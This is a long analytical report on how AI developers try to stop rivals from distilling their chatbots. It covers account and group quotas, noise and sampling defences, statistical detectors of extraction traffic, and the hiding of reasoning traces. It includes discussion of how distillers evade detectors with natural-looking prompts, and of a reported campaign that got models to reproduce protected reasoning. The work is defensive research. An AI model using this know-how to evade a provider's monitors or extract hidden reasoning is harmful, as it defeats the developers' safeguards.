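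The last two columns come from dividing rounded figures, and the Zhipu row is right only if the same 273 accounts sent all the requests. An office worker who chats with Claude through the day could easily send 26 messages, and a programmer using a coding agent, which sends a new request after each step, could send several hundred. Only Alibaba's busiest day looks extreme, and even that averages about one request per account every 100 seconds.

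These averages hide a lot of variation. In February, Anthropic said that Moonshot had used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, which means at least 3,400 each on average. Accounts also don't last long. If Anthropic had closed each of Alibaba's accounts after only a week, each would have sent about 165 requests a day instead of 26, which is still well within the range of an honest programmer.

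Suppose a distiller has *K* accounts and the developer allows each of them *c* answers. The most that the distiller can collect is

$$\text{answers} = K \times c$$

DeepSeek trained its distilled students on 800,000 samples. To hold a network of 25,000 accounts to that number, the developer would have to limit each account to 32 answers over the whole campaign, or less than one a day. Paying customers would not accept such a limit. Even that might be too high, because Anthropic reports significant gains in its own distillation experiments from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The distiller can also offset a lower limit by adding accounts, doubling their number if the developer halves the limit.

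Customer checks help by making extra accounts more expensive to set up. If an account costs *a* dollars to set up and yields *c* answers before the developer closes it, the setup adds *a*/*c* dollars to the price of each answer. Stricter checks raise *a*, and faster bans lower *c*. But a well-funded laboratory can still afford many accounts. If each of Alibaba's 25,000 accounts had cost $20, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would have been $500,000, or less than 2 cents an exchange.

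Prices are a weak limit for the same reason. At an assumed 10 cents an exchange, the campaign in the June letter would have cost $2.9 million, and the resellers' discounts would have reduced that to between about $290,000 and $860,000. A price high enough to deter a company of Alibaba's size would deter most honest customers first. Monthly subscriptions are an even weaker limit, since an extra request within the quota costs nothing. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

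### What a limit on linked accounts would need

The obvious improvement is to limit a group of linked accounts instead of each account alone. If the developer can sort the distiller's accounts into groups with an average of *m* accounts each, and allows each group *g* answers, the total becomes

$$\text{answers} = \frac{K}{m} \times g$$

How well a limit per group works depends on how many accounts the developer can link together. If it links 25,000 accounts into 25 groups of 1,000, a limit of 32,000 answers per group keeps the total at 800,000. If it finds groups of only ten, the same limit allows 80 million.

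Some links between accounts are easy to find. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests in coordinated bursts. But the networks also reach Claude through cloud companies, where the developer sees much less, so one company's records are often not enough. To connect the accounts, the developer would need the cloud companies to pass on enough about their customers, and other developers to share what they know about the same network. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend this kind of sharing, though honest customers would lose some privacy.

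Links can also join unrelated people. Everyone at a university may share a few network addresses, as may thousands of strangers using the same privacy service. In the example above, an honest company with 1,000 employees would reach its limit of 32,000 answers in 45 days if each employee sent about one request every 34 hours. The developer would have to raise the limit for organisations it had checked, much as exporters of dual-use goods deal more easily with buyers they know. A new company without a record would face the tightest limits.

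Even correctly linked accounts may not all serve a single distiller. One network that Anthropic described ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. In the Alibaba case, Anthropic found that some of the accounts were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A limit on the group would still reduce the volume of requests, but the developer would still not know whom to sue, and the limit would cut off a student using the same reseller along with a laboratory.

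The developer must also find new groups quickly. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic says it now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. That is the right approach, though the September figures suggest that it had not solved the problem by July. The advisory also suggests watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. These checks would help catch a distiller in a hurry, but probably not Moonshot's relay, which made about six requests per account per day.

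### Making each query cost more

Researchers have looked for ways to make querying a model more work for distillers without adding as much work for everyone else. In 2022 Dziedzic and colleagues proposed calibrated proof of work, in which a customer's computer must solve a puzzle before the customer can read an answer. The puzzle might be to find a number that produces a particular pattern when put through a scrambling function. It can only be solved by trial and error, and the server can make it harder by requiring a longer pattern. The server sets the difficulty by estimating how much the query reveals about the model, using tools from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an output reveals about the data behind it. Ordinary queries tend to reveal little, so they get easy puzzles. Dziedzic and colleagues reported that the method could make extracting a model up to 100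 times more work while at most doubling the work for ordinary users.

They tested image classifiers, and the method looks much less useful against a large laboratory copying a chatbot. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter had required 100 seconds of processor time, the total would have been 800,000 processor-hours, or $40,000 at an assumed five cents an hour. A company with data centres could easily afford that, though the puzzle is a real obstacle for a student with a laptop. The provider would also struggle to tell which queries deserve a difficult puzzle when the distiller is forwarding its own customers' questions.

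*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the answers less useful for distillation. It applies to services that return a numerical score for each possible answer, such as a classifier or a model taking a multiple-choice test. A student model learns more from the full set of scores than from the chosen answer alone, so Caliber adds random noise to the scores sent to any account the provider suspects of distillation. Other accounts get the true scores.

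The difficulty is in choosing how much noise to add, because an amount that barely affects one model can ruin another. Wang and colleagues measure the gap between the highest and second-highest scores on a set of test inputs and take the median, *S*. If the noise has variance σ², they define its intensity as

$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{S^2}$$

Measured this way, noise affected accuracy similarly across all the kinds of model tested. As noise increases, accuracy stays nearly level, falls steeply once the noise is large enough to reorder the top answers, and then flattens out. A provider can fit a curve to this pattern, choose the accuracy it wants a suspect to receive, and read off the noise required.

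A distiller could try to remove the noise by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the scores. Averaging *M* independent answers reduces the noise intensity from *v* to *v*/*M*, and Wang and colleagues prove that no other method does better in the worst case. If the noise has an intensity of 1 and the distiller can tolerate 0.1, it needs ten queries for every input. The provider can fix the noise for each input, so that repeating the identical question returns the same scores and averaging doesn't help.

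The calibration worked well when Wang and colleagues fitted the curve to each model. Across more than thirty combinations of models and datasets, accuracy missed the target by about 0.6 to 1.4 percent on average. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they aimed for 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of its normal score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and missed by at most 2.2 percent of the target. Student models trained on the noisy scores generally got worse as the provider increased the noise.

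The method's guarantee is much narrower, because the proof covers only recovering the true scores for a single input. A distiller learns from many inputs at once and can average out some of the noise in training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved how many queries a whole extraction requires. Even a tenfold increase in the queries needed per input might not prevent distillation, since 28.8 million exchanges would still cover 2.88 million inputs, over three times the number of samples that DeepSeek used.

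Caliber also depends on identifying the right accounts, and a distiller with thousands of accounts will probably have some that the provider doesn't suspect. Wang and colleagues argue that a provider can risk suspecting more accounts if the penalty is noise rather than a ban. That is true for the provider, but a wrongly suspected customer gets worse answers and may never find out. The Next Web makes the same complaint about the US agencies' advice that developers subtly alter answers to suspected distillers. Caliber's results are also about scores, whereas the campaigns against Claude collected text.

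### Using randomness to link accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Peking University, Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University, addresses distillation through many accounts. It cites Anthropic's February disclosure as part of the motivation for the work. The method doesn't require the developer to detect anybody.

Lossless anti-distillation sampling relies on a chatbot's answers being partly random. The server uses random numbers to pick each token from the model's probabilities, so the same question can get many different answers. Normally the server draws new random numbers for every request. With this method, it derives them from a secret key, the general meaning of the question, and how many times the account has asked about something similar.

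When two people ask for a proof of the same theorem for the first time, the server uses the same random numbers for both, so they get the same proof or a closely related one. If one of them asks again, the count goes up and the server uses new random numbers. Each person sees exactly the variety of answers that the model would normally give, and only somebody who compares answers across accounts could notice a difference. A distiller who asks for proofs of the same theorem from 50 accounts expects 50 independent examples but gets something closer to one example repeated 50 times.

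Diao and colleagues analyse how this affects training. A student learns from a sample of the teacher's answers, and its error on that sample differs from its error in general. If *K* accounts each collect *T* independent answers, their bound on this difference shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

In the simplest version of their method, where every request is for the same kind of thing, all the accounts receive the same *T* answers, and the bound shrinks only in proportion to

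$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

For a network of 25,000 accounts, the second bound is about 158 times larger. The bound covers only the error from having too few examples, so the student wouldn't necessarily score 158 times worse on a test. But the larger bound does mean that opening more accounts stops helping. The distiller has to send more queries from each one, which makes each account easier to notice.

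This would fix the weakness in ordinary account limits. If the value of the data depends on *T* but not *K*, a quota on each account also limits what the whole network can learn, and the developer doesn't need to work out which accounts belong together.

In their text experiments, Diao and colleagues used a Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion parameters as the teacher and three models with 7 or 8 billion as students, which they tested on mathematics and programming. In their image experiments, they divided the requests among 50 simulated accounts. In both cases, students trained on linked answers did worse than students trained on ordinary ones, while the answers each account received kept their quality.

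The protection is strongest against a distiller that uses many accounts to ask similar questions about one skill. Diao and colleagues chose that case because Anthropic had reported campaigns aimed at a few valuable skills. With varied questions, fewer answers share their random numbers, and the theory predicts a smaller effect. The protection would therefore probably be weaker against Moonshot's relay, whose customers were asking about whatever they were working on, and against transcripts bought from a reseller, which come from many unrelated people. Honest customers would lose very little, although several employees of one company might receive the same suggestion if they have separate accounts.

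## Detecting extraction in ordinary traffic

Bans, group limits and added noise all depend on the developer knowing which customers are distilling its model. A single request rarely reveals this. A student, a teacher, a company comparing chatbots and a distiller might all ask for a worked solution to the same physics problem, and answering any of them does no harm. Lee (2026) points out in *Inference-Layer Security* that even a prompt that trips a safety filter could be a typo or come from a curious researcher. Detectors therefore look for patterns across many requests.

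### Distances and similar pairs

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt at a general detector, designed to protect image classifiers. Attackers at the time typically began with a few real pictures and made more by altering them in fixed steps. For each new picture a customer sends, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier picture in the same class. An honest customer's distances should roughly follow a bell curve, whereas the attacker's fixed steps produce spikes. Once it has 100 distances, PRADA applies the Shapiro-Wilk test, whose score falls as the distances depart from a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the score drops below a threshold.

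On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA caught all three attacks tested, two of them within 140 queries, and raised no false alarms. On a traffic-sign classifier, the threshold that gave no false alarms missed one of four attacks. A stricter threshold caught that attack but also raised many false alarms over photographs of the same sign taken from an approaching car, which is the kind of series a self-driving car would send.

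PRADA was really detecting how those attackers made their pictures. *D-ADD* (2025) found it unsuitable against attacks that simply send pictures from another collection.

SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner proposed in 2021, flags accounts that send too many similar pictures. It uses an encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, trained so that similar pictures get similar lists. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), the method relies on a difference between how similar extraction queries are to one another and how similar honest queries are. In the original tests on images, it flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of honest accounts, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

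In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied both methods to text, much as their designers had intended. Both did about as well as flagging accounts at random. PRADA flagged 51.6 percent of honest query streams and 49.0 percent of attackers' streams. SEAT flagged 14.3 percent of honest users and 15.0 percent of attackers.

### Comparing a window of traffic with normal traffic

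Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector compares a batch of incoming queries, called a window, with past traffic that the developer believes to be honest. An encoder turns each query into numbers that reflect its meaning. The detector then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how differently two collections are distributed. It adds the average similarity between queries within the window to the average similarity within the normal sample, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two:

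$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

Here the *x*s are the *m* queries in the window, the *y*s are the *n* normal queries, and *k* is a similarity score between 0 and 1. If both sets contain the same mix of queries, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.5 within each set but 0.4 between them, the result is 0.2.

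The developer sets the alarm threshold by comparing pairs of normal samples 1,000 times and taking the value that 95 percent of the results fall below. This requires no examples of extraction, which is useful because a developer may have few confirmed ones. With one normal sample, the false-positive rate was 5.3 percent, close to the 5 percent the threshold implies. The detector averages each window's score over 20 normal samples, which makes the score steadier and reduced the rate to 0.3 percent.

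Liu, Guo and Dong tested fourteen pairings of extraction queries with normal ones. The extraction queries were medical questions, reading-test questions wrapped in a template, and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries included film reviews, news stories, reading-test questions, and real chatbot questions about medicine. Each window held 1,500 queries, and they varied how many came from an attacker. They also adapted PRADA and SEAT to work on the same windows.

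| Detector | Honest windows flagged | Caught at 5% extraction | Caught at 10% | Caught at 25% | Caught at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Detection needs a large window when extraction queries are a small part of the traffic. In a test on five of the pairings, with 5 percent of the queries coming from an attacker, MMD flagged 74.4 percent of 1,500-query windows but only 1.2 percent of 100-query windows. Alibaba's accounts averaged 26 exchanges a day in the campaign Anthropic described in June. At that rate, one account would take 58 days to fill the larger window, and the campaign lasted 45. The developer would have to pool queries from many accounts, and an alarm would not show which of them belonged to the distiller.

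The normal traffic in these tests was also much more uniform than a real chatbot's. Only one of the fourteen pairings used real chatbot requests, and those were all about medicine. Wikipedia text is fairly easy to notice among film reviews. But when the researchers mixed Wikipedia text into questions from two reading tests that are also based on Wikipedia, MMD detected only 4 percent of windows at the 5 percent level.

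### When the queries look natural

The benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026 included a harder case, SeqKD, whose prompts were mostly real chatbot requests. MMD flagged none of the SeqKD batches, but it flagged every batch from QEDKS, the method that generates its own questions and follow-ups. SEAT flagged 5 percent of the SeqKD batches and all of the QEDKS ones. PRADA flagged 5 percent of the SeqKD batches and none of the QEDKS ones.

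These tests were small, with 50 queries per batch, 20 batches per method and only four honest batches, so the rates aren't comparable with the June figures. But the small batches probably don't explain why MMD missed SeqKD, since in June it caught nearly all windows made up entirely of extraction queries, even windows of only 100 queries. More likely, SeqKD's prompts resembled those of other users.

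Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested detectors on WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations. He inserted simulated extraction campaigns of 50 accounts, each sending no more queries than a typical user. Methods that checked accounts one at a time caught at most 1 percent of the campaigns. MMD caught 60 percent of those using generated mathematics problems but 1 percent of those using random real prompts. It also raised false alarms in 11.6 percent of weeks, although Khilar had set its false-alarm rate to 1 percent. Ordinary traffic changes from week to week, which Liu, Guo and Dong's tests didn't reproduce.

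Khilar's best detector looks for groups of accounts whose topics deviate from normal in the same direction. He fixed its settings and then ran it on 17 later weeks. It caught the mathematics campaign in every week, but in only 57 percent of weeks when half the prompts were natural. Its false alarm rate was 1.9 percent. It caught a campaign designed to be as inconspicuous as possible in only 4 percent of weeks. Distillers made up at least 14 percent of the accounts in these tests. Khilar found no usable detector for when they made up 2.5 percent or less, and their share of a real provider's accounts is probably far lower than that.

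His explanation is that honest users also act alike. A class with a homework deadline asks about the same problems, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. A campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive honest group that week. Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the developer accepts false alarms in at most a fraction α. Then for any detector that uses only the queries,

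$$\text{chance of catching the campaign in a given week} \leq \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If such a group appears in one week in five and the developer accepts false alarms in 1 percent of honest weeks, the developer can catch the campaign at most 5 percent of the time. Better statistics can't raise that limit. The developer would need other information that separates the two groups, such as payment records.

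Staying hidden can reduce what the distiller learns. Khilar trained a small model that was poor at school mathematics on 3,000 answers from each campaign. The model gained 10.4 percentage points from the easily detected campaign and at most 4.4 from any that escaped every detector. But another small model, which already had the skill and mainly needed to learn the answer format, gained just as much from natural-looking prompts. A laboratory may therefore lose little by hiding if it is refining an ability its model already has. The evidence that hiding reduces learning comes from one very small model and one test.

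Khilar didn't simulate forwarded customer requests like those Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, but if those requests have the same mix as other traffic, his limit applies in full. Some large campaigns are run much less carefully. Anthropic linked the accounts in Alibaba's campaign partly because they all used one fixed prompt.

All these detectors also need a clean record of normal traffic. When Liu, Guo and Dong let extraction queries make up 5 percent of that record, MMD flagged 62.7 percent of the windows of normal traffic. Khilar considers such contamination the most serious threat to every detector he built. He advises developers to keep old copies of the record and check whether the alarm threshold has drifted.

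### How many flags are right

Even a very good detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because distillers are rare. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 99 percent of the distillers, or 990 accounts, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 999,000 honest accounts, or 9,990. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{990}{990 + 9{,}990} \approx 9\%$$

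If the developer banned every flagged account, it would close about ten honest accounts for every one that belonged to a distiller. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would leave 999 honest accounts flagged, and about half of all flags would be correct. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 percent would barely change either figure.

Liu, Guo and Dong's 0.3 percent is a false-flag rate per window, so it can't be used directly in this calculation. An honest customer who fills one window a week is checked 52 times a year. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a year would be about 14 percent.

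A developer may not know its own error rate, since it rarely learns for certain who was distilling. Lee simulated a provider's traffic, so the true offenders were known, and gave a detector a score that rises as it catches more offenders and flags fewer honest users, with 1 being perfect. The detector scored 0.993 against the truth but only 0.313 against the incomplete and sometimes mistaken labels that a provider's staff would have. The exact scores mean little because the data were synthetic, but a real company would have the same difficulty judging whether its bans were right.

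### After a flag

A developer can watch a flagged account, slow it down, ask for verification or ban it. The right choice depends on how likely the flag is to be correct and how much harm an error would do.

Monitoring doesn't interrupt honest customers' work, but staff may read private conversations, and a distiller keeps collecting answers while it goes on. At ten minutes a case, reviewing the 10,980 flags in the example would also take 1,830 hours, about a year's work for one person.

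Slowing an account limits how much it can extract while the developer investigates, and can produce evidence. Khilar proposes slowing a flagged group of accounts at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that shifted its work. But the test also flagged an honest team with a backup system 82 to 98 percent of the time, and it took twelve weeks.

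Verification is most useful when it uses information the first detector did not have. A second detector that read the same queries would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Suppose instead that a check of identity and payment records confirms 90 percent of the flagged distillers and clears 99 percent of the flagged honest customers. About 891 distillers and 100 honest customers would still be flagged, so about 90 percent of the flags would be right.

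A ban is hard to justify on the first flag alone. Liu, Guo and Dong recommend human review before enforcement and a clear way to appeal. Blocking a single request requires less certainty when its wording reveals its purpose, as in some attempts to obtain hidden reasoning.

Detectors are especially likely to flag researchers by mistake. Someone testing a model's safety or accuracy sends thousands of systematic questions, sometimes from several accounts, and collects every answer. When Khilar simulated honest groups running a standard mathematics test from ten accounts, his best detector flagged them every week. A ban could end an independent evaluation halfway through, and outsiders might reasonably suspect the developer of silencing a critic. Registering evaluators in advance would help, but it would also let the developer know who was testing its model.

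Heavy users may fare better under the defence described in *Let Them Steal* (2026), which activates only when the length, keywords and timing of queries all look suspicious for a sustained period. None of the paper's simulated honest users activated it, including medical students and people cramming for exams. But the margin was small. In the most demanding case, 95 percent of suspicion scores were at or below 0.57, and the threshold was 0.6. Real students may vary more than the simulated ones, so some could activate the defence.

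### Sharing signals between companies

A distiller banned by one developer can move to another, and a campaign spread over several companies may look small to each of them. These are reasons for companies to share information, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. Khilar's experiments suggest that even a partial tip could be valuable. When he gave his method 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, it identified 96 to 100 percent of all the accounts in the campaign. The conditions were favourable, because he also gave the method the number of accounts to look for, but another company's warning could supply the initial accounts.

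The privacy objection is strongest if companies exchange conversations. Customers' requests can contain medical details, source code and passwords, and customers who trusted one company with this information didn't choose to share it with its rivals. Companies could exchange more limited data, such as payment identifiers, network addresses and the fixed wording of a repeated prompt. But those can still identify people, including honest customers who share an address with a distiller.

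Sharing signals also raises a competition problem, because the companies are rivals and some of the people they flag may become competitors. A start-up that tests four developers' models before building its own could lose access to all four at once. Agreements between rivals to refuse the same customer generally raise concerns under competition law, and a joint blacklist would add to the suspicion that the no-competing-model clause already attracts. Details of a customer's usage could also reveal its plans to a company that sells a similar product.

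Both problems are smaller if companies share evidence but each decides for itself how to act on it. Even then, a second company's flag is weaker confirmation than it appears, because an evaluator who runs the same test on every leading model will look suspicious to every developer for the same innocent reason. A company that clears such a customer would also need to retract its warning with everyone who received it, or a successful appeal would restore only one account.

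## Withholding reasoning and altering answers

Even a distiller who evades detection receives only the text the developer chooses to send. The developer can leave out whatever is most useful for training, or change the model's answers so that a student model learns less from them. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported large successes from hiding their models' reasoning. The evidence for altering answers comes mostly from small models and is much less encouraging.

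### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Suppose a distiller asks a reasoning model a competition problem whose answer is 204. If the developer returns only the number, the student's loss on that example is −log *p*(answer | prompt), which covers two or three tokens. If the developer also returns the reasoning trace, the loss has two parts:

$$L = -\log p_{\text{student}}(\text{trace} \mid \text{prompt}) \;-\; \log p_{\text{student}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{trace})$$

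The trace may run to thousands of tokens, and training on each one adjusts the student's weights towards the teacher's way of working. The final answer is easy to predict once the student has written out a full solution. Without the trace, the student has to find a method itself, and it can learn almost nothing about the method from the number 204.

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, measured the effect of removing the working from a teacher model's answers, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. The student trained on answers to 10,000 prompts, including 3,000 maths problems and 3,000 programming tasks. Its score on the MATH-500 mathematics test was 67.8 percent with the working included and 31.4 percent without it. Removing the working did not lower its programming score, probably because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning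 behind it.

The maths result probably exaggerates how much withholding the working hinders a distiller. The student was already a capable chat model, and training on bare answers may have taught it to stop writing out its own working. None of Jiang's ten experiments includes the student without distillation, so some of the fall in performance could be damage that a distiller would notice and undo. The result is good evidence that bare answers make poor training material for mathematics, but weaker evidence that withholding the working would hold back a laboratory whose own model can already reason.

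Distillers behave as if reasoning traces are valuable. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers, and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's traces in a later phase of its campaign.

### How much a summary still teaches

Developers that hide traces often show customers a summary instead. In October 2026 Anthropic compared student models trained on full traces with student models trained on summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for a model to fix, those trained on full traces scored 80.4 percent and those trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent.

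The student trained on summaries solved 43 fewer of the 500 problems than the other student. It failed 44 percent more problems, which matters to a company trying to sell a coding agent. But it solved 89 percent as many, so a distiller that gets only summaries can still produce a strong coding model.

The summaries' contribution to that strength depends on the student's score before distillation. The summaries produced 72 percent of the improvement that full traces did if the student started at 50 percent, but only 44 percent if it started at 65 percent. Either way, the student would have gained a good deal from text the developer had already edited to protect itself.

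OpenAI ran a similar experiment on cybersecurity and published it on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the report, OpenAI trained one version of a base model on the teacher's exact traces and another version of the same model on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The version trained on exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, adds that OpenAI compared the two after supervised fine-tuning and a light round of reinforcement learning.

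The reinforcement learning matters because of a result from two months earlier. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, although a real laboratory would probably continue with reinforcement learning. When they added that stage, students trained on data that anyone can easily get from current APIs improved their reasoning as much as students trained on the full hidden traces. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it leaks enough to reconstruct a rough version of the trace.

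This result and OpenAI's may both hold, because the two experiments used different tasks and OpenAI's students had only a little reinforcement learning in which to catch up. A rough trace may be enough to get a student started, and it can then find the missing steps by trial and error. If so, hiding traces mostly raises the distiller's computing bill, which would be a serious obstacle for a start-up but a much smaller one for Alibaba.

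### How the companies protect traces

OpenAI has shown customers only summaries of its reasoning models' traces, and Anthropic has summarised Claude's since Claude 4. Google originally showed Gemini's traces but soon hid them, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives fear of distillation as the likely reason.

Hiding the trace is complicated because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Anthropic handles this by attaching an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to each response. The customer can't read the copy but sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue. Customers therefore hold the encrypted reasoning on their own computers, and the developer has to control what they can do with it.

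Anthropic and OpenAI now tie a model's reasoning to the conversation that produced it. For affected accounts, Anthropic returns an error if anything before a block of reasoning has changed, including the system prompt and the list of tools. The customer can choose to drop the block, so that the request goes through without Claude seeing that reasoning. OpenAI's interface drops the reasoning automatically if someone edits an earlier message.

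According to *Preserved thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, Anthropic can also leave out reasoning that an account sends back, and answer without it, if the reasoning came from another account that is no longer in good standing. This is one of the few measures that affect material a distiller has already collected, but it works only when the distiller sends that material back to Claude.

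OpenAI also trains its models to resist attempts to extract reasoning, and runs classifiers on their output. O'Shei reports that these classifiers check the instructions a model sends to outside tools, since a model could leak its reasoning there as easily as in an answer.

### OpenAI's September case

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes operators who got past the company's protection by having its models reproduce protected reasoning in readable form. It says the operators "did not break our encryption" or reach stored conversations.

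CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July and grew until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. At the peak, users averaged four prompts each, which no sensible limit on individual accounts would have stopped. OpenAI could recognise the campaign because the prompts followed a similar pattern.

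OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot and says it doesn't know whether the rest is connected. Outsiders can't check the attribution because OpenAI published no technical evidence for it, and the company told CyberScoop it was withholding further details for security reasons. The claim fits Anthropic's earlier accusation that Moonshot sought Claude's reasoning traces.

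The evidence that the flaw exists is stronger than the evidence about who exploited it. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, and OpenAI says that other companies' models have it too. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw on its own service, banned the accounts, tightened sign-up and shared information through the Frontier Model Forum. The fix presumably includes keeping reasoning within its original conversation.

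### What the reported falls measure

OpenAI's main evidence that its protection has improved is an internal test in which six AI models try to extract reasoning. Their success rate for reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written news brief, reports that the rate for reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

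These are success rates per attempt, and distillers make many attempts. A campaign as large as the one in Anthropic's June letter, 28.8 million exchanges, would obtain about 57,600 traces at a success rate of 0.2 percent, compared with 15.6 million at 54 percent. The smaller number is well below the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used for its distilled students, but nearly ten times the number of examples that gave Gudibande and colleagues' student most of ChatGPT's advantage on one narrow task. The calculation assumes that OpenAI wouldn't notice millions of failed attempts, so it surely overestimates what a distiller would get. It may also underestimate it, because real distillers could be better than the six models in the test.

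Anthropic's figure comes from actual traffic. In its October post, Anthropic says that new methods have cut "the amount of data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent", and describes the evidence as early. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim, that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The web summary of Anthropic's post makes the broadest claim, a fall of more than 90 percent in "the rate of distillation".

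The Reuters wording is probably the most accurate, and it doesn't support the broadest claim. If a distiller stops getting traces but still collects a million final answers a day, extracted reasoning tokens fall by 100 percent while distillation continues. Final answers include finished programs, which Jiang found nearly as useful without the explanation. A distiller that uses Claude to grade its own model's work, as DeepSeek reportedly did, may not need the traces.

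The range is also wide, since a 90 percent fall leaves ten times as much data as a 99 percent fall. If each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had yielded a trace, which is certainly too high an estimate, even a 99 percent cut would have left about 1.5 million traces, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it finds. If a distiller switched to a method Anthropic doesn't recognise, measured extraction would fall even though the extraction continued.

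Neither company's percentage measures the effect on student models. A fairer test would use a fixed budget to collect everything the protected service returns, train a student on it, apply reinforcement learning, and compare the result with a student trained on data from the unprotected service. The two companies' own experiments come closer to this test than their headline figures do. Anthropic's experiment suggests that a distiller limited to summaries would lose about nine points on a programming test, which is a useful protection but much less than a 99 percent reduction in capability.

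### Changing the teacher's choice of words

A developer that wants to protect final answers as well has to alter them. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, does so while the teacher is writing. It shifts the teacher's next-token probabilities towards tokens that should harm a student:

$$p_{\text{sent}}(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{teacher}}(t)^{1/\tau}\; e^{\lambda \Delta(t)}$$

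Here *t* is a possible next token, and τ is the temperature, the usual setting for how random the model's choices are. Δ(*t*) estimates how much training on that token would harm a student's performance, and λ sets the weight of that estimate. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. When λ is zero, the formula gives ordinary sampling.

Suppose the temperature is 1, λ is 0.1, and the teacher gives one token a probability of 60 percent and another 40 percent. If the estimated harm is 0 for the first token and 5 for the second, the second token's weight rises by a factor of about 1.65 and its probability goes from 40 to 52 percent. The second token is now slightly more likely than the first, and many such changes add up over a long answer.

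The developer doesn't know what student the distiller will train, so it estimates the harm with a small stand-in, called a proxy. It works out the direction *g* in which the proxy's weights would have to move for the proxy to get worse at some task, such as mathematics. It then moves the weights a tiny distance ε in that direction and checks how each token's probability changes:

$$\Delta(t) \approx \frac{\log p_{\text{proxy}}(t;\, \theta + \epsilon g) - \log p_{\text{proxy}}(t;\, \theta)}{\epsilon}$$

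The symbol θ stands for the proxy's original weights. If a token becomes more likely as the proxy gets worse, training a student to prefer that token should make the student worse too. The developer has to run both versions of the proxy for every token it sends, which raises the cost of each answer.

Raising the strength setting, λ, lowers the student's accuracy but also the teacher's. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They concentrated on values of λ up to 0.107, at which the teacher still gets at least 70 percent of the problems right. In that range, the method lowered the student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by 20 percent. The proxy was a Qwen model and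 the student a Llama model, so the harm carries over to a student from another company.

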